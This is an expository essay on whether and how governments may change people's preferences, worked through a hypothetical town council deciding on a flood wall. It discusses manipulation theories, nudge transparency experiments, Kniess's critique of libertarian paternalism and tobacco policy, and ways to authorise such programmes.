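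For the flood wall, the range runs from −20 to +30, so preferences alone don't settle whether to build it. Had support been 55 before the programme and 80 after it, the range would have been +10 to +60, and preferences at both times would have favoured the wall. When the range includes zero, the article's approach allows the council to consult other evidence about what is good for people, such as their health. But the council should not adopt a verdict outside the range, because it would then be imposing a view of welfare that the residents would not share under any of the conditions considered.

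This proposal is more modest than the others, and probably more realistic about what we can learn from preferences that a policy has changed. Its weakness is that the range depends on which conditions we include. If we add the preferences that the rival's course would produce, with only 25 residents still in favour of the wall, the range becomes −50 to +30. More persuasive programmes widen the range, so it restrains the officials who use it less. The article excludes conditions in which people are likely to be misinformed, but an honest course that changes what residents care about would still count.

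### People who have no earlier preferences

We can at least ask whether the preferences that living residents had before the course should count. We can't ask this about residents who have not been born but will live behind the wall in fifty years, because they have no preferences yet, and the ones they will have depend partly on what the town does now.

Suppose 100 people will live in the town then. If the council builds the wall, families will stay by the river, and 80 of the 100 will grow up to prefer life there. If it doesn't, families will move up the hill, and 80 will grow up to prefer the hill. By the same scoring as before, each outcome gets 80 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 180. Most people in each will be glad not to live in the other, so asking them later wouldn't break the tie.

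For a living person, we could use an inaction baseline, the preferences she would have had if the council had done nothing. That baseline is much less useful for an unborn person. If the council does nothing, the town will move uphill and she will learn to like the hill. That preference will be no more her own than a love of the river would have been. Mattauch and Hepburn add that we have no way to find out which way future people would want us to shape their preferences.

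Different people will also be born in each case, because where families live affects who meets whom and when they have children. A woman who grows up on the hill can't complain that she would have been better off by the river, because she would not have existed in that case. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Mattauch and Hepburn leave it aside, but they report that the philosopher John Broome thinks it undermines approaches based on preferences as well as those based on happiness. Broome recommends judging policies by the resources they leave behind.

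Resources are an appealing basis for comparison because solid houses and savings are useful to people with very different tastes. But even the value of resources depends on what people want, so a marina is worth little to a town whose residents have come to prefer the hill.

The safest basis for comparing outcomes is probably what future people will want under almost any preferences they could plausibly have. Hardly anyone, whether they live by the river or on the hill, will want to drown or drink dirty water. This justifies protecting the town from floods, but not necessarily by building a wall, since moving uphill would also keep people dry.

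Mattauch and Hepburn doubt that even the most basic preferences will stay fixed. They mention that people's willingness to take risks may change from one generation to the next, and that drugs or genetic modification might alter human nature. Changes in attitudes to risk matter especially here, because a generation that minded danger less would benefit less from a wall that protects it against an unlikely flood, though people who worry little about a small chance of disaster generally still want to survive one.

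### Making people easy to satisfy

If contentment is all that counts, the council could help future residents more cheaply by not building a wall and having the schools teach children that floods are natural and possessions unimportant. Suppose that with a wall, each of the 100 future residents would value life in the town at 8. With the lessons and no wall, each would value it at 9, even after losing a house. The total is then 900 with the lessons and 800 with the wall, so the lessons are better even before counting the money saved.

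Measuring happiness directly would not avoid this result. Mattauch and Hepburn mention the standard objection that people can adapt to severe poverty and become "happy peasants", although ending their poverty may still be desirable. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the related problem that institutions may shape the aspirations against which people judge how well their lives are going. A school that lowers its pupils' aspirations could raise their reported happiness for the rest of their lives.

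Becoming easier to satisfy can be an improvement. Someone who learns to enjoy cycling as much as driving, or to like beans, has gained something and may also become healthier. Mattauch and colleagues cite an estimate by Marco Springmann and others that a worldwide shift towards plant-based diets could reduce deaths by 6 to 10 percent by 2050. A new taste for beans is easy to defend because the person is no worse off in other ways.

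The children in the flood lessons are worse off in other ways, since they will lose their houses and perhaps their neighbours. One reason this matters comes from the philosopher Richard Kraut, who argues that something good for a person is good because of what it is like, and not merely because she wants it. If her wants changed and nothing else did, so that she no longer cared about having a dry house, it would still be good for her.

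The lessons may still be true. Many religious and philosophical traditions teach that people care too much about possessions, and a monk with one robe is not obviously worse off than a landlord. But the council has to defend that teaching on its merits. It can't rely on the pupils' contentment, for the same reason that it couldn't rely on the 65 votes to justify its course.

It also matters whether the loss was avoidable. Helping people accept a flood that has already happened is kind, and their peace of mind is a real gain. But if planners decide in advance to help people accept a flood instead of building a wall the town could afford, they are treating that peace of mind as compensation for a loss people didn't have to suffer.

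By comparison, the rival council's budgeting course looks harmless for the 15 residents whose minds it changed. It may even have been an improvement for them, since it made them happy with a tax cut they were going to get anyway. But it also took away 15 of the 40 votes that would have protected people who will live by the river in fifty years and can't vote now.

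## Which ways of changing preferences are manipulative

The rival council changed 15 residents' minds with a budgeting course. If it had used hypnosis instead, most people would object to the method, even if they thought the tax cut was the better policy and the residents were happy with it afterwards.

People usually call such means manipulation. Philosophers distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else it involves, which matters to a council that wants to change preferences without manipulating anyone.

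### What makes an influence manipulative

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, in which a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience goes out to buy some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) doubts that such messages work nearly so well, but agrees that they would be manipulative if they did. However, few ordinary tactics bypass reasoning completely. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, perhaps for days. Widening the definition to include every non-rational influence would make it far too broad, because it would then cover dressing up for a job interview or asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys.

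The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. People should also pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello reasons from that belief to murder. Iago doesn't bypass Othello's reasoning, but he is still a manipulator on this account because he knows that the suspicion is false and the jealousy unfounded.

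Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards. A friend who sincerely believed the rumour and warned Othello would be mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which it matters whether the belief or desire really is faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify what manipulation is.

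Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and could not easily notice. They compare two groups of friends. The first group parades fine martinis in front of a woman who ought not to drink, and she gives in. The second group knows she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulates her, even though she makes a better decision, because she doesn't know anyone is trying to influence it. They also require the hiding to be intentional, so a motorway that leads people to like driving does not manipulate them.

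Critics reply that much manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who pressure someone into smoking. Susser and colleagues accept that, on their view, these cases are not manipulation. They say the person being pressured has either acted on a bad reason or, if the pressure was irresistible, been coerced.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. In his example, from the television series *Mad Men*, the advertising executive Don Draper pitches a campaign for Kodak's new slide projector by showing pictures of his own once-happy family and talking about nostalgia. The clients cancel their meetings with other agencies, and Draper doesn't need to lie to them. Sunstein considers this kind of manipulation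 fairly benign.

Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgment. If we think the police were right to trick a kidnapper, it seems that they engaged his reflection sufficiently, so the trick no longer counts as manipulation. But Sunstein had already explained in a footnote that the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. On this reading, the trick can be justified and still be manipulative, though it leaves open how much reflection is enough.

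Sunstein's newer definition has a similar difficulty. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". People who disagree about what is sufficient will probably also disagree about what is respectful. In *Manipulation*, the book that contains this chapter, Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, but he admits that his definitions include something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong.

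### Four designs under each account

The accounts give different answers about some of the council's options. Suppose it chooses among these four:

- a default contribution to the flood fund, which the tax bill states plainly
- a poster showing a local street under water, with the council's name on it
- a school course that describes every past flood but never mentions what the tax cut would pay for
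- a citizens' assembly that hears balanced evidence and questions experts from both sides

| | Bypasses reasoning | Falls short of the influencer's standards | Is hidden | Engages reflection too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, for residents who never notice it | Only if the council thinks they should notice and counts on them not to | No | Borderline |
| Graphic poster | No | Only if the council thinks the fear is excessive | No | Borderline |
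| One-sided course | No | Only if the council thinks it is misleading | Yes, if the school presents it as balanced | Probably |
| Citizens' assembly | No | No | No | No |

The default is hard to classify because residents respond to it differently. One reads the bill, considers the contribution fair and leaves the box alone, while her neighbour pays the bill without reading it. The default bypasses only the neighbour's reasoning, and it may not change her preferences at all. Susser and colleagues think that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and help people overcome their weaknesses. The flood default is transparent too, but it relies on the neighbour's inattention to benefit somebody else.

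Whether the poster is manipulative can depend on facts that nobody can see by looking at it. Susser and colleagues discuss the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. An ordinary smoker understands roughly why they are there and how they work, so they are not hidden influences. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them, hoping that smokers would drink more, the same pictures would be manipulative. Likewise, the council's poster would be manipulative if a concrete company had secretly paid for it.

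True statements can also manipulate people. Minnesota told its citizens that 90 percent of them paid their taxes, to persuade the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. If 80 of the 100 residents pay into the fund because of the default, it would be worse for our council to tell the other 20 that four out of five of their neighbours have chosen to support the wall.

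The course shows a weakness in Noggle's 1996 account. A council that sincerely believes people should care more about future residents does not, by its own standards, make anyone's desires worse by increasing that concern. On this account, it could therefore use hypnosis without manipulating anyone, as long as it did not make their beliefs or emotions worse. A rival council that sincerely believed in thrift could do the same. The account works well for cynics, such as officials who exaggerate a risk they privately consider small. But people who want to reshape others' preferences are often sincere, and sincerity does not make hypnosis acceptable.

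Noggle has since extended his theory. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses the newer version, which he defended in a book the year before. The newer version treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes acting against one's better judgment. Suppose canvassers visit a resident every evening until she agrees to pay into the flood fund, although she still thinks she shouldn't. The newer account can count this as manipulation, but the hidden-influence account cannot, because she knows what the canvassers are doing.

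The assembly does best under all four accounts, but only because we assumed its evidence was balanced. Members' rankings may change, as they do in deliberative polls, but a change is not in itself a sign of manipulation. If the organisers secretly chose weak speakers to argue for the tax cut, they would be manipulating the members on every account except the strict version of bypassing. The strict version would not count this as manipulation because the members would still be reasoning about what they heard.

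No definition works in every case, and some philosophers doubt that any could. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is a problem. Here, the worrying features are that the default relies on inattention and the course leaves out half of the argument. The council can address both without first defining manipulation.

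### Whether a good purpose excuses it

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and because it displaces the choices of those whose lives are directly at stake. The second reason draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that people usually know their own interests best. It has less force in the flood-wall town, because the lives most at stake are those of people fifty years from now, and today's voters have no special knowledge of those people's interests. The first reason still applies fully, because a council that tricks a resident into caring about future people fails to treat her with respect, however much they benefit.

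Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Even if he is right to do it, manipulating her may still be wrong in some respect, in which case he should use an honest method if he has one that works.

A council that expects a deadly flood has a weaker justification than the interrogator. He has very little time, while the council may have years to argue openly for the wall. The terrorist is also trying to kill people, whereas the residents only want to pay less tax. The council's justification would be stronger if the river were already rising.

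### Closing options and opening them

An institution can also change what people want without influencing their reasoning directly, by taking an option away and waiting for them to stop wanting it. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference. He thinks less of the grapes because he can't have them, and he neither chose this change nor noticed what caused it.

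Elster distinguished this from two other ways wants can change. A person can change them deliberately, as a Stoic does when he trains himself to want less, or through experience, as someone who has lived in both the city and the country can come to prefer one. The difference shows when an option becomes available again. If somebody lowers the branch, a fox who has tasted the grapes and disliked them will still refuse them, but one who was only consoling himself will probably eat.

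Elster holds that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, and that satisfying them is a poor measure of how well an institution serves people. Suppose our council passes a rule forbidding any tax cut for thirty years. Some residents may gradually stop wanting one. The council has announced the rule and has not lied or exploited anyone's inattention, so none of the four accounts clearly counts this as manipulation. Yet the residents' later contentment would be weak evidence in favour of the rule.

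But it can be sensible to adapt to what is possible. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Imagine a violinist who loses her hearing and takes up painting, which eventually matters to her as much as music did. She prefers painting because music is no longer an option, but it would be strange to call her preference defective or say she should keep longing for the violin. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by whether the person endorses them.

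The painter would probably endorse her preference. But the girl who does not want to learn to read might endorse hers too, because the people who kept her out of school also taught her what a girl should want. Endorsement is good evidence only if the person can judge the preference by standards that did not come from the same restriction. The council's second vote raised the same difficulty.

It therefore helps to ask who removed the option and whether they could restore it. No one caused the violinist's deafness or can reverse it, so adapting to it doesn't deprive her of anything she could otherwise have had. The girl's family, however, could send her to school tomorrow. If she learns to read, she can still decide that she dislikes books, and can read arguments against compulsory schooling. A change is easier to defend when people can return to their old way of life, because they can then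 show that the change was a mistake by going back.

This favours designs that add options without removing others, such as building a tram line without demolishing the roads. It also favours letting people reconsider. Stockholm's voters could reject the congestion charge after trying it, and the flood-wall council could likewise build the first section of the wall and hold another vote before committing the rest of the money.

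Giving someone more options does not excuse every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class gives her new career options and makes her better at reflecting on her life, so she ends up more autonomous. But the teacher may still have wronged her by manipulating her instead of explaining why the class was worthwhile.

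### Telling people about the nudge

A publicity requirement forbids officials from using methods they could not openly defend to the people they influence. Thaler and Sunstein adopted this principle from the philosopher John Rawls. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, thinks ethical objections are less likely to succeed when a nudge has a legitimate purpose and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. He believes that some nudges are manipulative but most are not.

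A council could satisfy a weak version of the requirement by announcing once, on its website, that it uses defaults. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes this kind of transparency from a stronger kind, which allows people to recognise each nudge when they meet it. He also suspects that nudges work best when people don't notice them. If so, a default that met the stronger version of the requirement would be less effective.

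Experiments suggest that this conflict is usually small for defaults. For example, almost all of the terminally ill patients studied by Halpern and colleagues kept their answers after the researchers told them about the defaults.

These patients learned about the default after they had chosen, when they may already have become attached to their answers. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) therefore told some people about the default before they filled in a hypothetical version of the same kind of medical form. The default still influenced them.

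In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave participants €10 and let them donate part of it to climate protection. Some groups had a default donation of €8. The default raised donations, and telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly reduce this effect.

In *Nudging healthy food choices*, Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016) compared three snack shops at railway stations. One stayed as it was, another moved healthy food next to the till, and the third did the same but put up a sign explaining why. Both shops that moved the food sold more healthy products, with no difference between them, but did not sell fewer unhealthy ones. With one shop in each condition and a single week of follow-up, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the sign.

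These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use defaults honestly, but they don't show that people who know about a default agree with it. People may keep it because they don't care enough to change it or don't know how to correct for its influence. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that people considered defaults fairer when companies disclosed them, but that disclosure did little to weaken them. The defaults had less influence when people had to spell out their own preferences. A council that wants to know what residents think should therefore ask them rather than rely on a notice disclosing the default.

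The notice is still a useful minimum test. Suppose again that 80 of the 100 residents pay into the flood fund by default, compared with 30 when they have to choose. The council then prints on the bill, "We ticked this box for you because most people leave it as it is." If 78 still pay, the default keeps 48 of its 50 extra contributors, so it does not depend on secrecy. If only 35 pay, it loses 45 of the 50, and the council should stop using it.

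None of these experiments tested a programme meant to change what people care about. A default can still work after people are told about it, because ticking a box to change it is a nuisance, but a course doesn't have that advantage. Pupils who learn that their lessons are supposed to win votes for a wall may start to argue with the teacher. The course would then be less effective, but the pupils would be judging its arguments for themselves.

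### Training people instead of steering them

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff recommend boosts as an alternative to nudges in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). A boost improves people's competence to make their own decisions, for example by teaching them to understand statistics or control their attention. It needs their active cooperation, so it is hard to use without their knowledge. Its effects should also last after the training ends, whereas a default may stop working as soon as somebody removes it.

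Flood risk is a good subject for a boost. A river with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about a 39 percent chance of flooding at least once in fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), though many people would consider the annual risk negligible. A resident who learns this calculation can also use it for fires, burglaries and car accidents, and can check the council's claims about the wall.

The council's decision to teach the calculation is not neutral, even though the calculation is equally useful to someone who cares about future residents and someone who only wants to know when to sell her house. A rival council could teach compound interest, which shows that €100 invested at 3 percent a year grows to about €438 in fifty years. That lesson is also true and useful, and it makes the tax cut look better. Each council would be teaching its residents a real skill, but one chosen because it helped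 the council's own side. Teaching both would be fairer, though somebody would still have to decide what else to teach.

Some skills favour certain ends. Training in self-control helps people follow their long-term plans when tempted, which is welcome if those plans reflect what they really value. But if Hausman's friend with the chocolate mousse really loves food, the training would only help her follow her ascetic upbringing instead. Practice in imagining the lives of future people is even more one-sided, unless the trainer also asks people to imagine the lives of present residents who are struggling to pay their taxes.

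An even-handed boost may also leave people's preferences unchanged. The resident who gives future people half the weight of present ones could become excellent at statistics and still vote for the tax cut without making any mistake. To win her vote honestly, the council would have to give her reasons to care more about future residents, and those reasons may not convince her.

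## Who may decide what people should come to want

Suppose the council has a good purpose and uses only honest methods. The wall would save lives, the course presents both sides, and a notice beside the box explains why it is ticked by default. A resident could still object that she elected the council to look after the roads and the budget, and never asked it to improve her values. Her complaint is about authority, so the council can't answer it by pointing to its good purpose or honest methods.

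### Kniess's dilemma

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism because nudges steer people for their own good but leave them free to choose otherwise. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, finds two main arguments for it. One is that governments should promote people's welfare as those people judge it. The other starts from Sunstein's point that governments can't avoid influencing choices. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and may as well choose one that helps customers get what they want.

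Kniess replies that governments can't avoid influencing preferences either. Nobody loses a passion for burgers because a cafeteria hid them in a corner one day. But if the law made that layout permanent, and some people never ate in any other kind of cafeteria, their tastes would probably change. People may also take a default as advice, or try it and find that they like it. This creates a dilemma for libertarian paternalists:

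- If unavoidable influence justifies steering people's choices for their own good, it should also justify steering their preferences. That would be ends paternalism, which libertarian paternalists reject. They would also lose their measure of welfare, because the government would be changing the preferences that define it.
- If unavoidable influence does not justify steering preferences, it does not justify steering choices either. Libertarian paternalists then lose their most original defence against critics who want no paternalism at all.

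Sunstein admits that nudges can involve some ends paternalism but calls it modest. For example, fuel-economy labels might lead car buyers to care more about efficiency and less about speed. Kniess considers three things that "modest" could mean:

- Nudges might promote only ends that people already have, but then they would not be changing anyone's ends.
- They might affect only unimportant ends, such as tastes in cars. But somebody has to decide which ends are unimportant, and some defaults concern serious matters, such as whether children attend religious education unless their parents object.
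- They might have only weak effects on what people care about most, as the philosopher Sarah Conly believes. Kniess agrees that a conservative Christian won't change her mind about abortion because somebody rewords the question. But laws on schooling, work and marriage influence people for decades, and experiments on unfamiliar choices with low stakes tell us little about that.

The dilemma is a bigger problem for the argument from unavoidable influence than for nudging. A libertarian paternalist could drop that argument and still defend enrolling Edna automatically, because she already wanted to save. The council can't make the same defence, because 60 of its residents did not want the wall.

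### Goods that people want whatever else they want

Perfectionists think governments should promote a good life, defined by objective values such as health rather than by what citizens happen to want. A perfectionist council could argue that caring about later generations is part of living well. Critics reply that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, and that a government disrespects them when it ignores their views. Officials who promote the good may also be mistaken, corrupt or repressive. Some liberal perfectionists try to meet these objections by favoring non-coercive methods and treating autonomy as central to a good life.

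Kniess offers a contractualist alternative, in which governments follow principles that people could justify to one another as equals. He borrows John Rawls's idea that people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be or what they will value. They would want what Rawls calls primary goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Kniess thinks they would also authorise some paternalism as insurance against their own bad judgment.

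On this view, when people's preferences are easily influenced, the government should design institutions that leave them with more primary goods. When their preferences are firm, the government may help satisfy them only if they are compatible with fair institutions and satisfying them would not encourage future preferences that leave people with fewer primary goods. So if most people in a society like an unhealthy diet but sometimes forget to follow it, the government should not remind them, even if they would welcome the reminder.

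This approach also helps with the case of the girl who does not want to learn to read. Reading would be useful to her for almost anything she later decides to do, so the teacher does not have to choose between her present preferences and those of the educated woman she might become.

However, it doesn't settle whether the town should build the wall, because safety and money are both primary goods. Kniess leaves such trade-offs to democratic deliberation. He admits that this can look circular, since citizens' preferences would decide the policies that then shape those preferences. He replies that deliberation makes the policies legitimate and that free discussion also lets people revise what they want. That reply works better if the discussion comes before the programme, because after ten years of the council's course, many participants would already have taken it.

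### The case of tobacco

Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, applies a similar argument to smoking, which kills more than 8 million people a year. Some governments want to do more than help smokers quit. In 2023, for example, the British government published a plan for a "smokefree generation". Such proposals would stop sales to anyone born after a certain date, so that future people never come to want cigarettes. Other policies are meant to make smoking less socially acceptable.

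Liberals have several ways to defend such policies without admitting that the policies change preferences for people's own good, but Kniess finds none of them sufficient. One defense is that smoking harms other people, but a government can protect non-smokers by banning smoking in public places, and smokers may save the state money on pensions by dying early. Another is that smokers would not want to smoke if they were fully informed and rational. But people also choose careers and partners without being fully informed or rational, and they would object if the government tried to correct those choices.

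Kniess accepts that the policies change preferences and argues that they are compatible with liberal neutrality, the principle that a state should not favour any particular conception of the good life. He thinks a state can be neutral in its aims and justifications but not in its effects. For example, legalising same-sex marriage helped reduce hostility towards gay people. Leaving everything to the market would shape preferences too. Tobacco companies, for instance, taught boys to associate smoking with daring and girls to associate it with empowerment.

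A neutral state may therefore protect what Kniess calls generic goods, such as health, wealth and freedom, which people need for almost any way of life. He wants the state to secure enough health for people to pursue a reasonable range of plans, not as much health as possible. The state also owes something to people who do not exist yet, because its choices now influence what they will want. Kniess mentions foot-binding, which governments discouraged partly for the sake of people who would otherwise have grown up wanting it.

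Kniess then considers how the policies would affect three groups. Adult non-smokers would lose an option that few of them use. A New Zealand study put the rate of taking up smoking at 3.1 percent among people aged 20 to 24 and below 1 percent among those over 34. Future people would have no attachment to cigarettes, and without the policies many of them would start as teenagers and regret it later. Current smokers would lose the most, but a ban based on date of birth would still let them buy cigarettes. He concludes that if the policies are justified, it is mainly because they benefit future people, who outnumber present smokers if we count enough generations.

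This argument is strong for cigarettes, which are addictive and deadly and do little to open up other options, but weaker for the council's programme. Future residents would benefit from the wall, but the tax cut, unlike a cigarette, gives people money, which is a generic good, so a rival council could use the same argument to justify teaching thrift.

Neutrality also leaves it unclear what the council may teach. Kniess says it is undisputed that governments may discourage preferences that threaten justice, such as a desire to harm others. If today's residents owe future residents protection from drowning as a matter of justice, the council can teach this duty without taking sides about the good life. But it would take sides if its schools taught that longtermism is correct. Many people who think it wrong to let future residents drown do not believe that the value of their actions depends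 mainly on the very distant future.

### When the law may try to change preferences

Sunstein argued in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986) that the law should change private preferences mainly when a collective-action problem prevents a desirable change. Such a problem arises when everyone would be better off if they all changed, but nobody gains by changing alone. Porat builds on this argument in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, using organ donation as an example. Almost everybody may want donation to be common while preferring not to donate their own organs.

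In the flood-wall town, many residents might be glad to care more about future people if their neighbours did too, but not want to be the only ones making sacrifices. The council would then have a good case for its course, because it would be helping residents make a change they wanted but could not make alone. But it would need evidence of this wish before the course began.

According to Kniess, Sunstein went further in 1991 and argued that democratic governments should sometimes override preferences to promote people's welfare or autonomy, for example when women have accepted unfair roles to avoid stigma. That position is hard to reconcile with his later defence of nudges on the grounds that they respect people's own ends.

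Porat thinks the usual objections are also weaker when a preference harms other people, when companies created it for profit, or when it came from ignorance or a lack of opportunities. Racism is one of his main examples. Racial discrimination is often hard to prove in court, and racist parents may pass their attitudes on to their children, so a government that waits for a provable injury may act too late.

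He adds that changing a preference can be less burdensome than punishing the behaviour. A smoker who no longer wants to smoke loses little when the law bans smoking in public. This is true, but a government could use the same argument against almost any freedom. It could defend a ban on protests, for example, by saying that people who have stopped wanting to protest lose little.

Methods also differ in how much pressure they put on people and whom they target. Porat distinguishes four kinds:

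| | Directed at the people whose preferences may change | Working through other people or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Fining people for smoking | Restricting how companies cultivate new wants |
| Soft | Teaching values in schools | Making colleges accessible to communities that have avoided them |

Coercion can have the opposite of its intended effect. Porat says that Prohibition in the United States strengthened many people's desire to drink. Bans may work better on people who have not yet acquired the preference.

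Soft methods leave people freer, but Porat warns that they can be harder to monitor. Unlike a ban, which is public, a subtle campaign may work only while its purpose is unclear. A government could gradually adopt stronger methods, or move on to more personal matters such as sexuality. Porat therefore wants governments that shape preferences to do so openly, so the public can debate the programme and courts can review it.

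### Officials have preferences too

The people who run such a programme have their own views and interests. Porat imagines a conservative administration encouraging opposition to abortion and a liberal one encouraging support for it, whatever the effects on welfare. Companies may also try to influence officials, as when a fast-food chain lobbies for a campaign that makes people like its food. Schubert's warning about self-interested policy makers therefore applies even if the official in charge has nothing to gain personally.

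Honest officials also make mistakes. Häußermann (2019), in *Nudging and Participation*, draws on Schubert and others to argue that planners may be as biased as the people they are trying to help. Planners also lack the information they would need to steer people towards what those people really want: which biases they have, how those biases interact and what they already do to counteract them. For example, a resident who underestimates the risk of a flood may have bought insurance on her sister's advice, and the council won't know that. Without such knowledge, planners may rely on their own preferences or those of experts, so that nudges reinforce whatever is already respectable.

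This applies equally to officials who care about the long run. They may have no financial interest in the flood wall and still be wrong about what the town will need in fifty years. Future residents can do little to correct them, because those residents won't be able to complain until the officials have retired.

### Four ways to authorise a programme

The council could seek authority for its programme in several ways. They differ in whose preferences decide, and when.

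| Procedure | Whose preferences decide |
|---|---|
| Prior consent | The residents', before the programme |
| Participation in design | Those of the residents who help to design it |
| A law with an expiry date | The majority's, before the programme and again when the law is due for renewal |
| Later review | The reviewers', after the programme |

Odysseus gave prior consent when he told his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The council could likewise hold a vote on the course before it starts. Some of the 60 residents who want the tax cut might agree to a course that could change their minds. But a majority can't consent for everyone else, so a voluntary course would be better. If 20 of the 60 attended and 12 of them changed their minds, 52 residents would favour the wall, and the council would not have tried to change anybody who refused. The other 48 would have lost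 an ordinary vote. Prior consent isn't possible for children, who are too young to give it, or for people who have not been born.

Häußermann argues that citizens should help design the nudges that will influence them. He thinks they can agree to rules that keep their future behaviour in line with their values or help them reach particular goals. Their agreement then justifies the nudges, rather than an official's guess about their true preferences. In the town, residents could choose the speakers for both sides and decide how large the default contribution should be. They also know things about their own lives that officials don't. But the people who come to planning meetings may already be unusually interested in flood walls, so the council should select at least some participants at random. Residents who don't take part still won't have agreed to the nudges.

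A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to win the argument again. Stockholm's trial of congestion charges had a fixed end followed by a vote. But if the course changes residents' values, those same residents will decide whether to renew it, so the vote is less likely to stop a course that converted people than one that annoyed them. The council could reduce this problem by setting the conditions for renewal before the course begins. It might require that residents know more about the river afterwards and that supporters of the tax cut agree the course treated their case fairly. An expiry date suits the course better than the wall, which will need maintenance for fifty years.

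Reviewers from outside the town would not have taken the course, but they might bring their own preferences. They would need a record of what residents thought beforehand, because people forget how much their attitudes have changed, as Eliasson found in Stockholm. They could also act only after the course had affected people. They could end it, but they could not restore residents' earlier values without running another programme to change them back.

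The council can combine these procedures, and probably should when a programme is meant to change values. A voluntary course that residents helped design, with an expiry date and an outside review, would be much easier to defend than one the council introduced on its own.

### What approval surveys measure

Governments can also point to surveys, which often find that people like nudges. In 2016, Lucia Reisch and Sunstein reported surveys in six European countries in which majorities supported most of the nudges, though support was noticeably lower in Hungary and Denmark.

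Such results suggest that the public does not object to nudging in general. But many of the nudges in these surveys, such as calorie labels, help people pursue goals they may already have, so we can't infer that the same people would approve of a programme meant to change what they care about. A majority may also approve of a nudge aimed mainly at a minority.

Surveys on smoking seem more relevant because they ask the people whose preferences the government wants to change. Most smokers say they wish they could quit, and a large majority of former smokers are glad they quit. Kniess gives several reasons to be careful with these answers. Smokers may say what they think is socially acceptable. Taxes and stigma may have caused some of their regret, in which case the government would be citing preferences it helped to create. Smokers can also want to quit without wanting the government to make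 them.

Former smokers are also a selected group. Suppose 20 out of 100 smokers quit by choice and 18 of them are glad. Their 90 percent approval doesn't tell us how the other 80 would feel if a ban forced them to stop. Even if those 80 later approved of the ban, Kniess would not accept their approval alone as a justification. A government could nudge people into an official religion and later point to how satisfied they were with it.

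The council would get better evidence by surveying residents before the course and telling them its purpose. It could ask, "Do you want us to run a course that may lead you to care more about people fifty years from now?" If 70 of the 100 said yes, at least 30 of them would be people who wanted the tax cut. The course could not have influenced their answers, although earlier schooling and campaigns might have.

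### High stakes and lasting mistakes

Longtermists can argue that these procedures are too slow when so much is at stake. If thousands of people will live behind the wall over the centuries, a small increase in concern for them could do a great deal of good. Kniess's argument about tobacco also depends on large numbers of future people. But if the council teaches the wrong values, many future people may suffer.

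A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the council thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the values it wants to teach are good. Each generation gains 10 units of welfare if they are good and loses 10 if they aren't. The council can either make the programme permanent or let people review it after one generation. For now, assume the review always stops a bad programme and never stops a good one.

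| Number of generations | Expected gain if permanent | Expected gain with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 67 |
| 100 | 400 | 697 |

With ten generations, for example, the permanent programme scores 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, while the one with a review scores 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67. As the number of generations grows, acting becomes more valuable, but so does being able to correct a mistake. The advantage of being able to do so rises from 27 units to 297.

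Real reviews make errors. Let *d* be the chance that the review stops a bad programme and *e* the chance that it stops a good one. With these numbers, the review is worth having if 0.3*d* is greater than 0.7*e*. A review that stops half of all bad programmes is therefore worth having only if it stops fewer than about 21 percent of good ones.

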